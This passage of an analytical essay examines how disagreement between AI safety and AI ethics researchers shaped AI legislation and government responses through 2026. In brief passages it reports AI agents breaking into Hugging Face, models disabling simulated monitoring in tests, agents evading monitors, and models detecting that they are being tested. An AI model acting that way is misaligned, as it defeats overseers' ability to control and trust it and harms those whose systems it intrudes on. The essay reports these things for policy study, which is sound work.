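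On balance, the lighter requirements are the most convincing explanation, because they also help explain why companies opposed the bill less strongly and experts agreed more easily. The working group still mattered, because Newsom had asked for science, and a report by researchers he had chosen, one of them a critic of the earlier bill, made it much easier for him to sign. This resembles Löblová's account of demand, in which officials sometimes want experts to make a decision look legitimate. Support from Li, Ng and LeCun might not have saved SB 1047. Its opponents would have lost their best-known names, but the companies would still have had their money and their reasons for wanting a veto.

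### How much evidence a law needs

Newsom's call for evidence was part of a wider argument among researchers about when governments should regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence should guide policy, but warn that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay. They compare demands for such proof with the tobacco industry's calls for more research into whether smoking was harmful.

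Casper and his colleagues argue that a legislator who waits for proof will be slowest to act on the risks that are hardest to study, however serious those risks are. Companies control access to their models and can choose which results to publish. Researchers find it easier to study harms that they can count, or that have happened before, than gradual social changes or unprecedented disasters. Casper and his colleagues conclude that the first laws should produce evidence, and they list 15 measures that would do this, such as requiring companies to document their risk assessments and report incidents.

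In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, put more weight on proof. They want scientific understanding rather than hype to inform policy. A government that acts on a mistaken theory may burden useful products and still miss the real danger, as Li thought SB 1047 would. But Bommasani and his co-authors also want policy to speed up the collection of evidence through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who examine models.

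These recommendations overlap a good deal with those of Casper and his colleagues. The remaining dispute is about what to do before the evidence arrives. The imaginary policymaker's answer depended on a measure's cost, its chance of working and the loss it would avert. Suppose a disclosure rule costs $10 million and, if the danger is real, has a one in ten chance of averting a $10 billion loss. The rule is worth having if the danger is more than 1% likely. If it cost $500 million instead, the danger would have to be more than 50% likely.

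People who put the danger at 5% and at 60% should therefore agree on the first rule and disagree on the second. This may be why SB 53 was easier to defend than SB 1047 to people who disagreed about the risk. Critics of the "evidence-based" position worry for the same reason that governments will pass disclosure laws and stop there. Unless someone specifies in advance what the disclosures would have to show to trigger stricter rules, opponents can keep asking for more evidence.

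### The pause letter and the distraction argument

The complaint that SB 1047 neglected present harms was already familiar in AI policy. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if the companies refused. Bengio and Russell signed the letter, which eventually received more than 30,000 signatures, according to Bristow and colleagues.

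The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of large language models. The four researchers publicly objected to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as marking AI-generated content so people can recognise it, but said its warnings about powerful machine minds drew attention away from companies already exploiting workers, taking data and reinforcing discrimination. They wanted regulation to make companies open about their systems and accountable for what those systems produce.

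According to the distraction argument, warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. Some critics add that these warnings help companies by making their products sound powerful. Bristow and colleagues report that some alignment researchers worry, in reply, that dealing only with present harms while ignoring uncontrollable AI would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The experiments with headlines found no such distraction among the public.

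California's record is some evidence that debate about catastrophic AI risk may not distract legislators from present harms. The year's biggest argument was about catastrophe, but in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills addressing present harms, which he called "specific, known risks" from AI. The debate may still have distracted legislators, since without it they might have passed more of these bills or made them stronger.

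Distraction could also affect which remedies politicians consider. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) discusses a November 2023 speech in which Vice President Kamala Harris described threats to humanity and threats to vulnerable groups as parts of a single problem. Chen accepts that this was clever politics, but fears that once every harm becomes a matter of safety, governments will respond with audits, technical standards and reports, and will leave alone the surveillance and the loss of workers' power that make AI profitable. On this view, if safety and ethics researchers stopped opposing each other, ethics researchers could lose the reforms they care most about. The headline experiments do not test this version of the argument, because they measured how worried people were and not which policies they had in mind.

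No government imposed the pause, but the reply from Gebru, Bender and their colleagues was probably not the reason. The companies were unwilling to stop, and politicians feared losing ground to other countries. In April 2023, a group of Members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act wrote that they disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention.

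### A parliamentary committee weighs the testimony

Britain's House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had to judge between experts when it wrote *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Its 41 expert witnesses disagreed widely about the danger. The committee sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive and how severe they would be. It thought that AI would make cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and child abuse material worse in the near term. It did not expect a catastrophe within three years, but could not rule one out. It judged that a threat to human existence would almost certainly not appear within three years and was very unlikely within ten.

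Although the witnesses disagreed, the committee recommended mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models and warned that large companies might gain too much influence over the rules. This supports the view that policymakers can use disagreement if they have the time and staff to examine it.

The committee's conclusions were less favorable to researchers who worry about extinction. It said that the government had become too narrowly focused on extreme risks, and that fears about human survival must not distract it from nearer problems and opportunities. Those researchers had access but not much credibility on their main point. This may have been more because their evidence was weak than because they had opponents. The committee asked what was likely within a few years, and in early 2024 many of these researchers would have put the probability of extinction in so short a period fairly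 low.

### Lobbying with and without a split

Companies have an obvious motive to encourage quarrels among people who want to regulate them. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece by a member of the safety community, gives the example of Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who urged people to focus on current problems, such as detecting AI-generated content, and not on speculative future risks. The piece suggests that Meta wanted to stir up infighting to prevent any regulation. This is an inference about Meta's motive, and many researchers with no connection to Meta were saying much the same as Clegg.

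A better test is whether companies supported laws against present harms when they had the chance. According to *Transformer*, an industry association appeared to have led the successful campaign against a 2024 Connecticut bill that dealt largely with discrimination by AI systems. At least some of the industry opposed both kinds of regulation but used the distraction argument against only one.

If the split were the main reason regulation fails, measures that both camps supported should do clearly better. *Transformer* names two, President Biden's 2023 executive order and the EU's AI Act. Both took effect despite heavy lobbying. In 2023, two-thirds of the meetings that Members of the European Parliament held about AI were with industry and its trade associations. But Biden was already sympathetic and did not need Congress to issue his order, and the European Commission had proposed the Act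 in 2021, before most of the public quarrels began. Support from both camps also did not stop President Trump from revoking the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Safety groups and ethics groups won their clearest joint victory that summer, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans in Congress had proposed the ban, which many technology companies wanted, and both groups had campaigned against it. This fits Stix and Maas's hope that people with different worries could unite behind a limited measure. However, state attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety campaigners also opposed the ban, and senators had more to fear from them than from AI researchers. The researchers were a small part of a winning coalition, in Sebenius's sense.

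The fight over state laws continued into 2026. Trump signed executive orders to limit them and chose a voluntary arrangement in which American intelligence agencies examine advanced models before their release, according to TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State. Its programme on the subject covered the researchers' familiar dispute. Aaron Scher of MIRI warned that building superintelligent AI with current methods would go catastrophically wrong, while LeCun saw the greatest danger in a few companies controlling the AI through which people get their information. Other sceptics repeated the distraction argument and added that strict rules might favour the largest companies over smaller competitors. Trump emphasised the race with China, a reason that did not depend on the researchers' disagreement.

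## AI policy decisions after rival groups gave the same warning

Researchers who opposed each other over SB 1047 and the pause letter have also signed the same warnings, sometimes alongside the heads of the companies they criticise. If Stix and Maas are right, governments should respond more strongly to these joint warnings. Three were published between 2023 and 2025, and employees and executives of AI companies added two more in 2026.

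### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and hundreds of professors and company researchers. LeCun did not sign, nor did Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the pause letter two months earlier but thought extinction was only one poorly understood risk among many.

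The signatories asked for the risk to be treated as a priority but proposed no policy. This made the sentence easy to sign, but it also makes it hard to say whether governments complied. Politicians did hear it. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech that September. In November, British prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most advanced systems could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

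The summit and institutes that followed the statement are probably the best evidence that a united warning raises credibility and access. But Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement appeared, and most governments were already looking for an AI policy because of ChatGPT. Neither the summit nor the institutes required companies to do anything.

### A coalition against one clause

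The groups that helped defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025 did not need to agree about the danger of AI, because they wanted only to remove one clause from a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also opposed the ban in a newspaper article, while OpenAI and several large investors wanted federal rules to override state rules.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the ban makes senators look more united than they were. Just before it, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a five-year version of the ban, with exceptions for children's safety and for artists, but Blackburn then abandoned the deal. Senators who had supported the ban, including Cruz, voted to remove it once they expected to lose. A coalition that included AI researchers won, but Blackburn, whose state has a large music industry, may have had more influence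 on the result than the whole coalition.

The victory also left open whether Congress would override state AI laws. The Trump administration has again proposed that it do so, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

### A ban until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that they could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. They included Hinton, Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. LeCun and the heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign.

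Under this proposal, disagreement among scientists would keep the ban in place. In 2024, however, Lofgren and Eshoo treated disagreement as a sign that California lacked the evidence for a restrictive law. The same disagreement can therefore support arguments for or against restrictions, depending on whether politicians think the companies or their critics should have to prove their case.

Congress did little about the idea for almost a year. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence covers the ability to speed up AI research, enter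 secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut it down. By the time the bill was introduced, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, so the 2025 signatories were only partly responsible for it.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed it as companies.

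The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down if necessary, but did not ask them to do so. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with the White House.

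The companies agreed on this while disagreeing about open models. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that only days earlier Anthropic had declined to join an industry statement in favour of open models and instead published its own warning about authoritarian governments and misuse. "Pacing the Frontier" still reached 1,324 signatures.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

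1. each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way;
3. democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, agreed with Amodei within hours, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also lists Hassabis among Amodei's supporters. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of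 Meta did not join them, although his chief scientist had signed in July, and neither did LeCun or Marcus.

Amodei wrote that the pause some people had wanted in 2023 made little sense at the time, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. He also wrote that pacing did not mean halting. The alignment and capabilities communities had moved closer together, but people who wanted a complete stop still thought his plan was inadequate.

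### The response in Washington

President Trump rejected the idea two days later. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the fears of extinction were overstated, and said that the companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would hand the lead to China. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as a way to hold back China's AI development.

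Both American parties were divided over AI policy. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* contrasts Johnson with Anna Paulina Luna, a fellow Republican who wanted a special session on AI. Among Democrats, Sanders's supporters wanted a ban while others preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, opposed any light-touch bill and any weak federal standard that overrode state laws.

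The companies' agreement did not extend to this bill either. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Stix and Maas had hoped that people with different worries could agree on a measure, but here people shared a worry and still disagreed on the measure that legislators would have to vote on.

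However, none of the lawmakers quoted by Roll Call or in AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) gave disagreement among researchers as a reason to wait. Senator Rick Scott pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, said that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the House's AI caucus, thought that several bills already had enough support to pass but that party leaders were holding them back. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for acting before the midterm elections as "essentially shut" by 16 September.

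On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models and try to stop them from hacking into other systems, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside evaluator checks them again, and a board committee oversees this work. The accord is voluntary and provides no common auditor or testing method. Zuckerberg, who had not backed Amodei's essay, spoke for the accord at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

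The accord partly meets Amodei's request for outside evaluators, so the companies' warning may have had some influence. But it leaves out the limits on the pace of development that his essay was written to argue for. It mostly relies on self-policing, which Johnson and Trump had wanted before the companies came to the White House.

Nearly every leading company signed the 2023 sentence and the 2026 accord because they required so little, while none of the companies' leaders signed the proposal to ban superintelligence. We should therefore be careful about concluding that united warnings don't work. Warnings that unite rivals tend to be modest, and governments may respond modestly because the signatories asked for little.

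### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the elections on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

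Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted and every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that this leaves room only for light regulation.

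The FRONTIER Act, the bill with the best claim to support from both parties, may now be losing that support. The bill, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would make companies publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, but would also override state laws on AI development for three years. The override put off some safety advocates and Democrats. Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes.

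In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved from general steps to legislation, proposing five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that legislators had still not agreed on the core of a bill, on whether to override state laws, or on whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

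Illinois and California both passed AI laws in 2026 while members of Congress were still exchanging drafts. State and federal legislators could read the same conflicting experts, so disagreement among researchers can't easily explain why the states moved faster. Party control is a better explanation. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in each state, while a federal bill had to get past a hostile president, a reluctant Speaker and several committees with overlapping responsibilities. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and will soon have worked in both legislatures.

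### When a company warns about its own product

People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests. A company that calls its own technology dangerous may frighten customers and invite regulation, so the pacing letter and Amodei's essay arguably deserve unusual trust. Rahm Emanuel, who was Obama's chief of staff after the 2008 financial crisis, told AP that he had never before known an industry or chief executive to ask for oversight.

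Another reading is that the warnings are good for business, because they make the product sound powerful, rules with high fixed costs hurt small competitors most, and a general slowdown protects whoever is ahead. Brad Knott, a Republican congressman, said he distrusted big companies that wanted to use the power of government against their competitors. His colleague Troy Downing argued that executives who were really afraid could stop the work in their own companies, so "there's something else going on there". Both remarks appear in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026).

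Suppose a policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance of danger, and then a company warns her. If she thinks the company would warn her 60% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it was not, the warning raises her estimate to 40%. If she thinks the second figure is 40%, because the company likes the publicity, her estimate rises only to about 14%. Warnings from other companies with the same motive add little. Agreement between rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic is less independent than it looks, because they compete for the same investors and would both gain from rules that kept newcomers out.

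Downing's argument is weaker than it sounds. The signatories of the July letter accepted that slowing down alone would put any company at a disadvantage. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer a slower race. A sincerely frightened company might well keep racing and ask the government to restrain everyone, but an insincere one could do the same, so we can infer little about a company's motives from this behaviour.

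A company's sincerity is easier to judge from what it gives up on its own. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is some evidence of sincerity, because it exposes the company to embarrassment without binding its rivals. Anthropic would give up less under its other proposals. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is the outcome Knott suspects him of wanting. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

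Karpf and Knott both distrust the AI companies' motives but draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, while Knott fears that regulation would suppress competition. Such distrust therefore damages the companies' standing without settling what the government should do. It can also spread to people outside the companies, because a politician who has heard Altman and Bengio give the same warning may assume they have the same reasons. Alignment researchers gain access to policymakers when powerful executives repeat their arguments, but may lose some credibility.

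### Disagreement or lack of attention

Many people who brief lawmakers about AI think policymakers seldom hear about the danger. These briefers have a stake in that view, because their organisations exist to hold such meetings and raise money for more of them. Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, wrote in 2025 that very few of the more than 70 British parliamentarians she had briefed were up to date on AI or its risks.

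The head of another advocacy group counted about 40 sitting members of Congress in mid-2026, or 7%, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of it. The number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Researchers with so little access to policymakers can't lose much standing by contradicting each other in meetings.

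Some briefers also blame their own side for being too polite. In one case, about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, sent a joint submission to an international consultation without naming a specific risk. They worried that officials who doubted any named risk would dismiss the whole document. The organisations presented a united front, but officials learned nothing from the submission about which dangers the groups feared.

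The account fits 2025 better than late 2026. In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, members of a House subcommittee spent a meeting telling experts about their fears, according to AP. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone but the government should seriously fund safety research. Mark Beall, who lobbies on AI policy, warned that the country could lose its lead if Congress neglected national security.

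The lawmakers were paying attention, and the experts, though they disagreed, still proposed things for them to do. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said he had no faith that Congress would act in time. He didn't complain that the experts were confusing him. In June, Amodei made a similar complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing political institutions to a talking tree from *The Lord of the Rings* that is wise but extremely slow.

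By December most Americans were paying attention as well, and 64% said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose institute wants mandatory audits of AI companies, told AP she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier. She credited public engagement and the new state laws, and did not mention agreement among experts. Lack of attention was probably an obstacle until early 2026. Since then, the president's opposition and the divisions within Congress have been bigger obstacles.

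### Separating agreement from the summer's incidents

The companies' warnings came in the same months as the most serious AI security incidents so far. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Anthropic then reported less severe incidents of its own. If policymakers became more willing to act, either the rival groups' agreement or the incidents could be the reason.

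The incidents also helped cause the agreement. Amodei says he changed his mind because of AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. A policy credited to the united warning may therefore be an indirect result of the incidents.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before either the hacking disclosures or the July letter. The Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were under way by 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites unnamed sources who attributed the talks largely to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week. If they are right, one researcher's resignation influenced the Senate more than the letter signed by over a thousand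 researchers who stayed in their jobs. But Thune and Klobuchar had worked on a similar bill in the previous Congress, and Coxon's warning might have made little impression without the hacking. Amodei's essay may have sped up the talks, since Thune said he spoke to Klobuchar on the night it appeared.

The contents of the bills are better evidence of what legislators were responding to. We would expect bills that propose ways of controlling the pace of development if legislators were responding mainly to the companies' joint request, and rules about hacking, shutdowns and runaway agents if they were responding mainly to the incidents.

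| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Controls the pace of development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Only by emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the government may order it | No |
| Testing programme | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | No |
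| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Standards for identifying AI agents on a network and cutting them off | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | No superintelligence, and no advanced development until an agency exists | Yes |

The four proposals with sponsors from both parties deal mostly with what went wrong in July. The only proposal that would directly slow development comes from the left of the Democratic caucus, and it goes much further than the companies want. Similarly, the accord asks companies to prevent unintended hacking but does not mention slowing development. This suggests that the incidents were the main cause, but it is not decisive, because legislators may find a kill switch easier to explain to voters than a limit on AI research, whatever first caught their attention.

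Earlier cases also suggest that incidents influence policymakers more than agreement among experts does. In 2023 and October 2025, people from several communities agreed in public without an incident comparable to those of 2026, and no binding federal law followed. In 2014, the White House paused gain-of-function funding after a series of laboratory accidents, although virologists were openly split. These cases are too few to settle the question, and the gain-of-function pause needed no vote in Congress. A better test would be a serious AI incident about which the companies and the researchers disagreed, followed by decisions in several legislatures. Until one occurs, the incidents of 2026 seem to explain the activity in Congress better than the agreement that followed them does.

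## Reports and joint statements that present disagreement to governments

Joint warnings about AI left out most of what their signers disagree about, which is partly why so many people could sign them. An official drafting a rule also needs to know about those disagreements. Researchers have tried four ways of handling them in writing: assessment reports, agreed research agendas, agreements on a policy but not on the reasons for it, and texts that opponents write together.

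### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 summit in Britain wanted a regular review of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to lead it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. In the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe how they produced it:

1. More than 30 writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on early versions.
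2. Experts whom 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have nominated read the combined draft, along with senior researchers, companies and civil society groups.
3. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility.

Governments therefore help choose the readers but cannot change the text. By contrast, member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's team also does not recommend policies.

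People who disagree with much of the alignment community contributed to the 2026 edition. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually, was a senior adviser alongside Hinton. Roel Dobbe, whose criticism of safety researchers had been cited by Lofgren and Eshoo in arguing against SB 1047, commented informally. The writers included Charlotte Stix, as well as Casper and Bommasani, who had published rival papers on how much evidence a law needs. Bengio and colleagues call that problem the "evidence dilemma" and leave governments to resolve it.

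The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a split among experts over loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and people can regain it only with extreme difficulty or not at all. Some experts find this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so great. The report traces the split to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use their abilities against people, and where people will deploy them. It then reviews the evidence on each. For example, models had disabled simulated monitoring in laboratory tests, but agents still failed at the long tasks that an escape would probably require. The report covers evidence up to December 2025, and its account was out of date by the following summer.

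This is more useful to an official than just saying that experts disagree, because she can see which of the three questions her decision depends on. If she is deciding whether AI agents may operate a power grid, she controls the answer to the third herself. But "some experts" and "others" could describe an even split or a nine-to-one split. Koehler's experiment suggests that readers who hear from both sides in this way will overestimate how evenly experts are split.

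The review process that Bengio and colleagues describe has no provision for dissenting notes. A reviewer who loses an argument may get a qualifying sentence, or nothing. The text carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio. This protects dissenters, but readers don't learn what the dissenters think.

Reports can also leave out whole subjects. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise with the most capable systems, and leaves out much of what the AI ethics community studies. The narrower scope probably made the text easier to agree on, but a minister who reads only that edition won't see much of the divide between safety and ethics researchers.

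Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, nominated an expert for the first edition but is not on the 2026 list of countries that did so. The report's effect on laws is hard to trace and may come more through the people who wrote it than through citations. For example, Bommasani and Scott Singer, who both helped write the 2026 edition, had also been lead writers for the California working group whose report Wiener used in drafting SB 53.

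### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members from candidates recommended by the Secretary-General. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year the panel is to summarise the evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, for governments to discuss at a UN meeting. Like Bengio's team, the panel may not prescribe policy.

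The panel's scope is therefore much wider, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the efforts that cover the subjects they leave out. Its membership rules also favour countries with few AI companies, whose researchers may care less about superintelligence than about who benefits from AI. But the panel's 40 members have to write one summary together, so they will still be tempted to choose wording that none of them objects to.

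The Assembly approved the panel's first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Disagreement among the experts can't have caused this objection, because the panel had not yet published anything.

### Agreed research agendas

Singapore's government has brought researchers together to agree on the narrower question of what they should study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A committee of eight drafted it, and participants commented over several rounds until it contained what the organisers call "points of broad consensus". The contributors included the head of MIRI, staff from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, and researchers from leading Chinese universities.

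Such a mixed group could agree because the organisers had excluded the most divisive subjects, much as the organisers of Asilomar had. The document covers technical research but not policy research. Contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers. The writers avoided a dispute over definitions by explaining how they would use words such as "alignment" without claiming that their usage was better than anyone else's. A document of this kind omits ideas with few supporters, so a reader can't tell whether the contributors rejected such an idea or never discussed it.

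The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is more useful to officials. It sorts the research into seven policy areas, which cover sexual abuse images and psychological harm to users as well as loss of control, and explains what is holding each area back. On child safety, the science is fairly mature, and the main obstacle is that companies have not adopted common standards. On loss of control, researchers still need tests that work when a model detects that it is being tested. An official could reasonably conclude that child safety needs rules and loss of control needs research grants.

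The contributors had unusually good access to governments. A Singaporean government agency helped write both editions, and staff from the EU's AI Office and from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes took part. It is less clear whether any government has changed its spending as a result. A research funder would have to rank the topics, but the 2026 edition lists priorities under each policy area without ranking the areas.

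### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

The idea of incompletely theorised agreement, which Stix and Maas recommended, comes from a 1995 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He observed that judges with incompatible theories of law often agree on how to decide a case by giving modest reasons and leaving their theories out. Similarly, one legislator may vote to protect an endangered species because she thinks nature has value in itself, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought that silence about deeper reasons also made defeat easier to accept, since the losers don't have to hear a court reject their most important beliefs.

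Stix and Maas recommend the method when a disagreement looks intractable and action is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as one of its achievements.

Compulsory reporting of AI incidents is a policy that safety and ethics researchers could both support. Suppose a legislature is considering this rule:

1. A company must tell a regulator about any serious incident involving its AI systems within 15 days.
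2. The regulator must publish the report within 90 days, without details that would help an attacker.
3. Outside researchers may apply to see the records behind it.

An ethics researcher might support the rule because people seldom find out why an algorithm turned them down for a job or a benefit. Published reports would reveal patterns and help those people seek a remedy. A safety researcher might support it because an agent that evades a monitor today could be an early version of something much worse, and companies have little reason to publicise such evasions. Both can support the rule without agreeing on whether AI could kill everyone or whose problems should come first.

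The safety researcher and the ethics researcher need to agree on what counts as a "serious incident". SB 53 mostly limits reports to events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a biased hiring system would not count. The EU AI Act's broader definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Even this might not cover an agent that evaded a monitor without hurting anyone, so the safety researcher would want to add near misses. The ethics researcher could accept that without giving up much.

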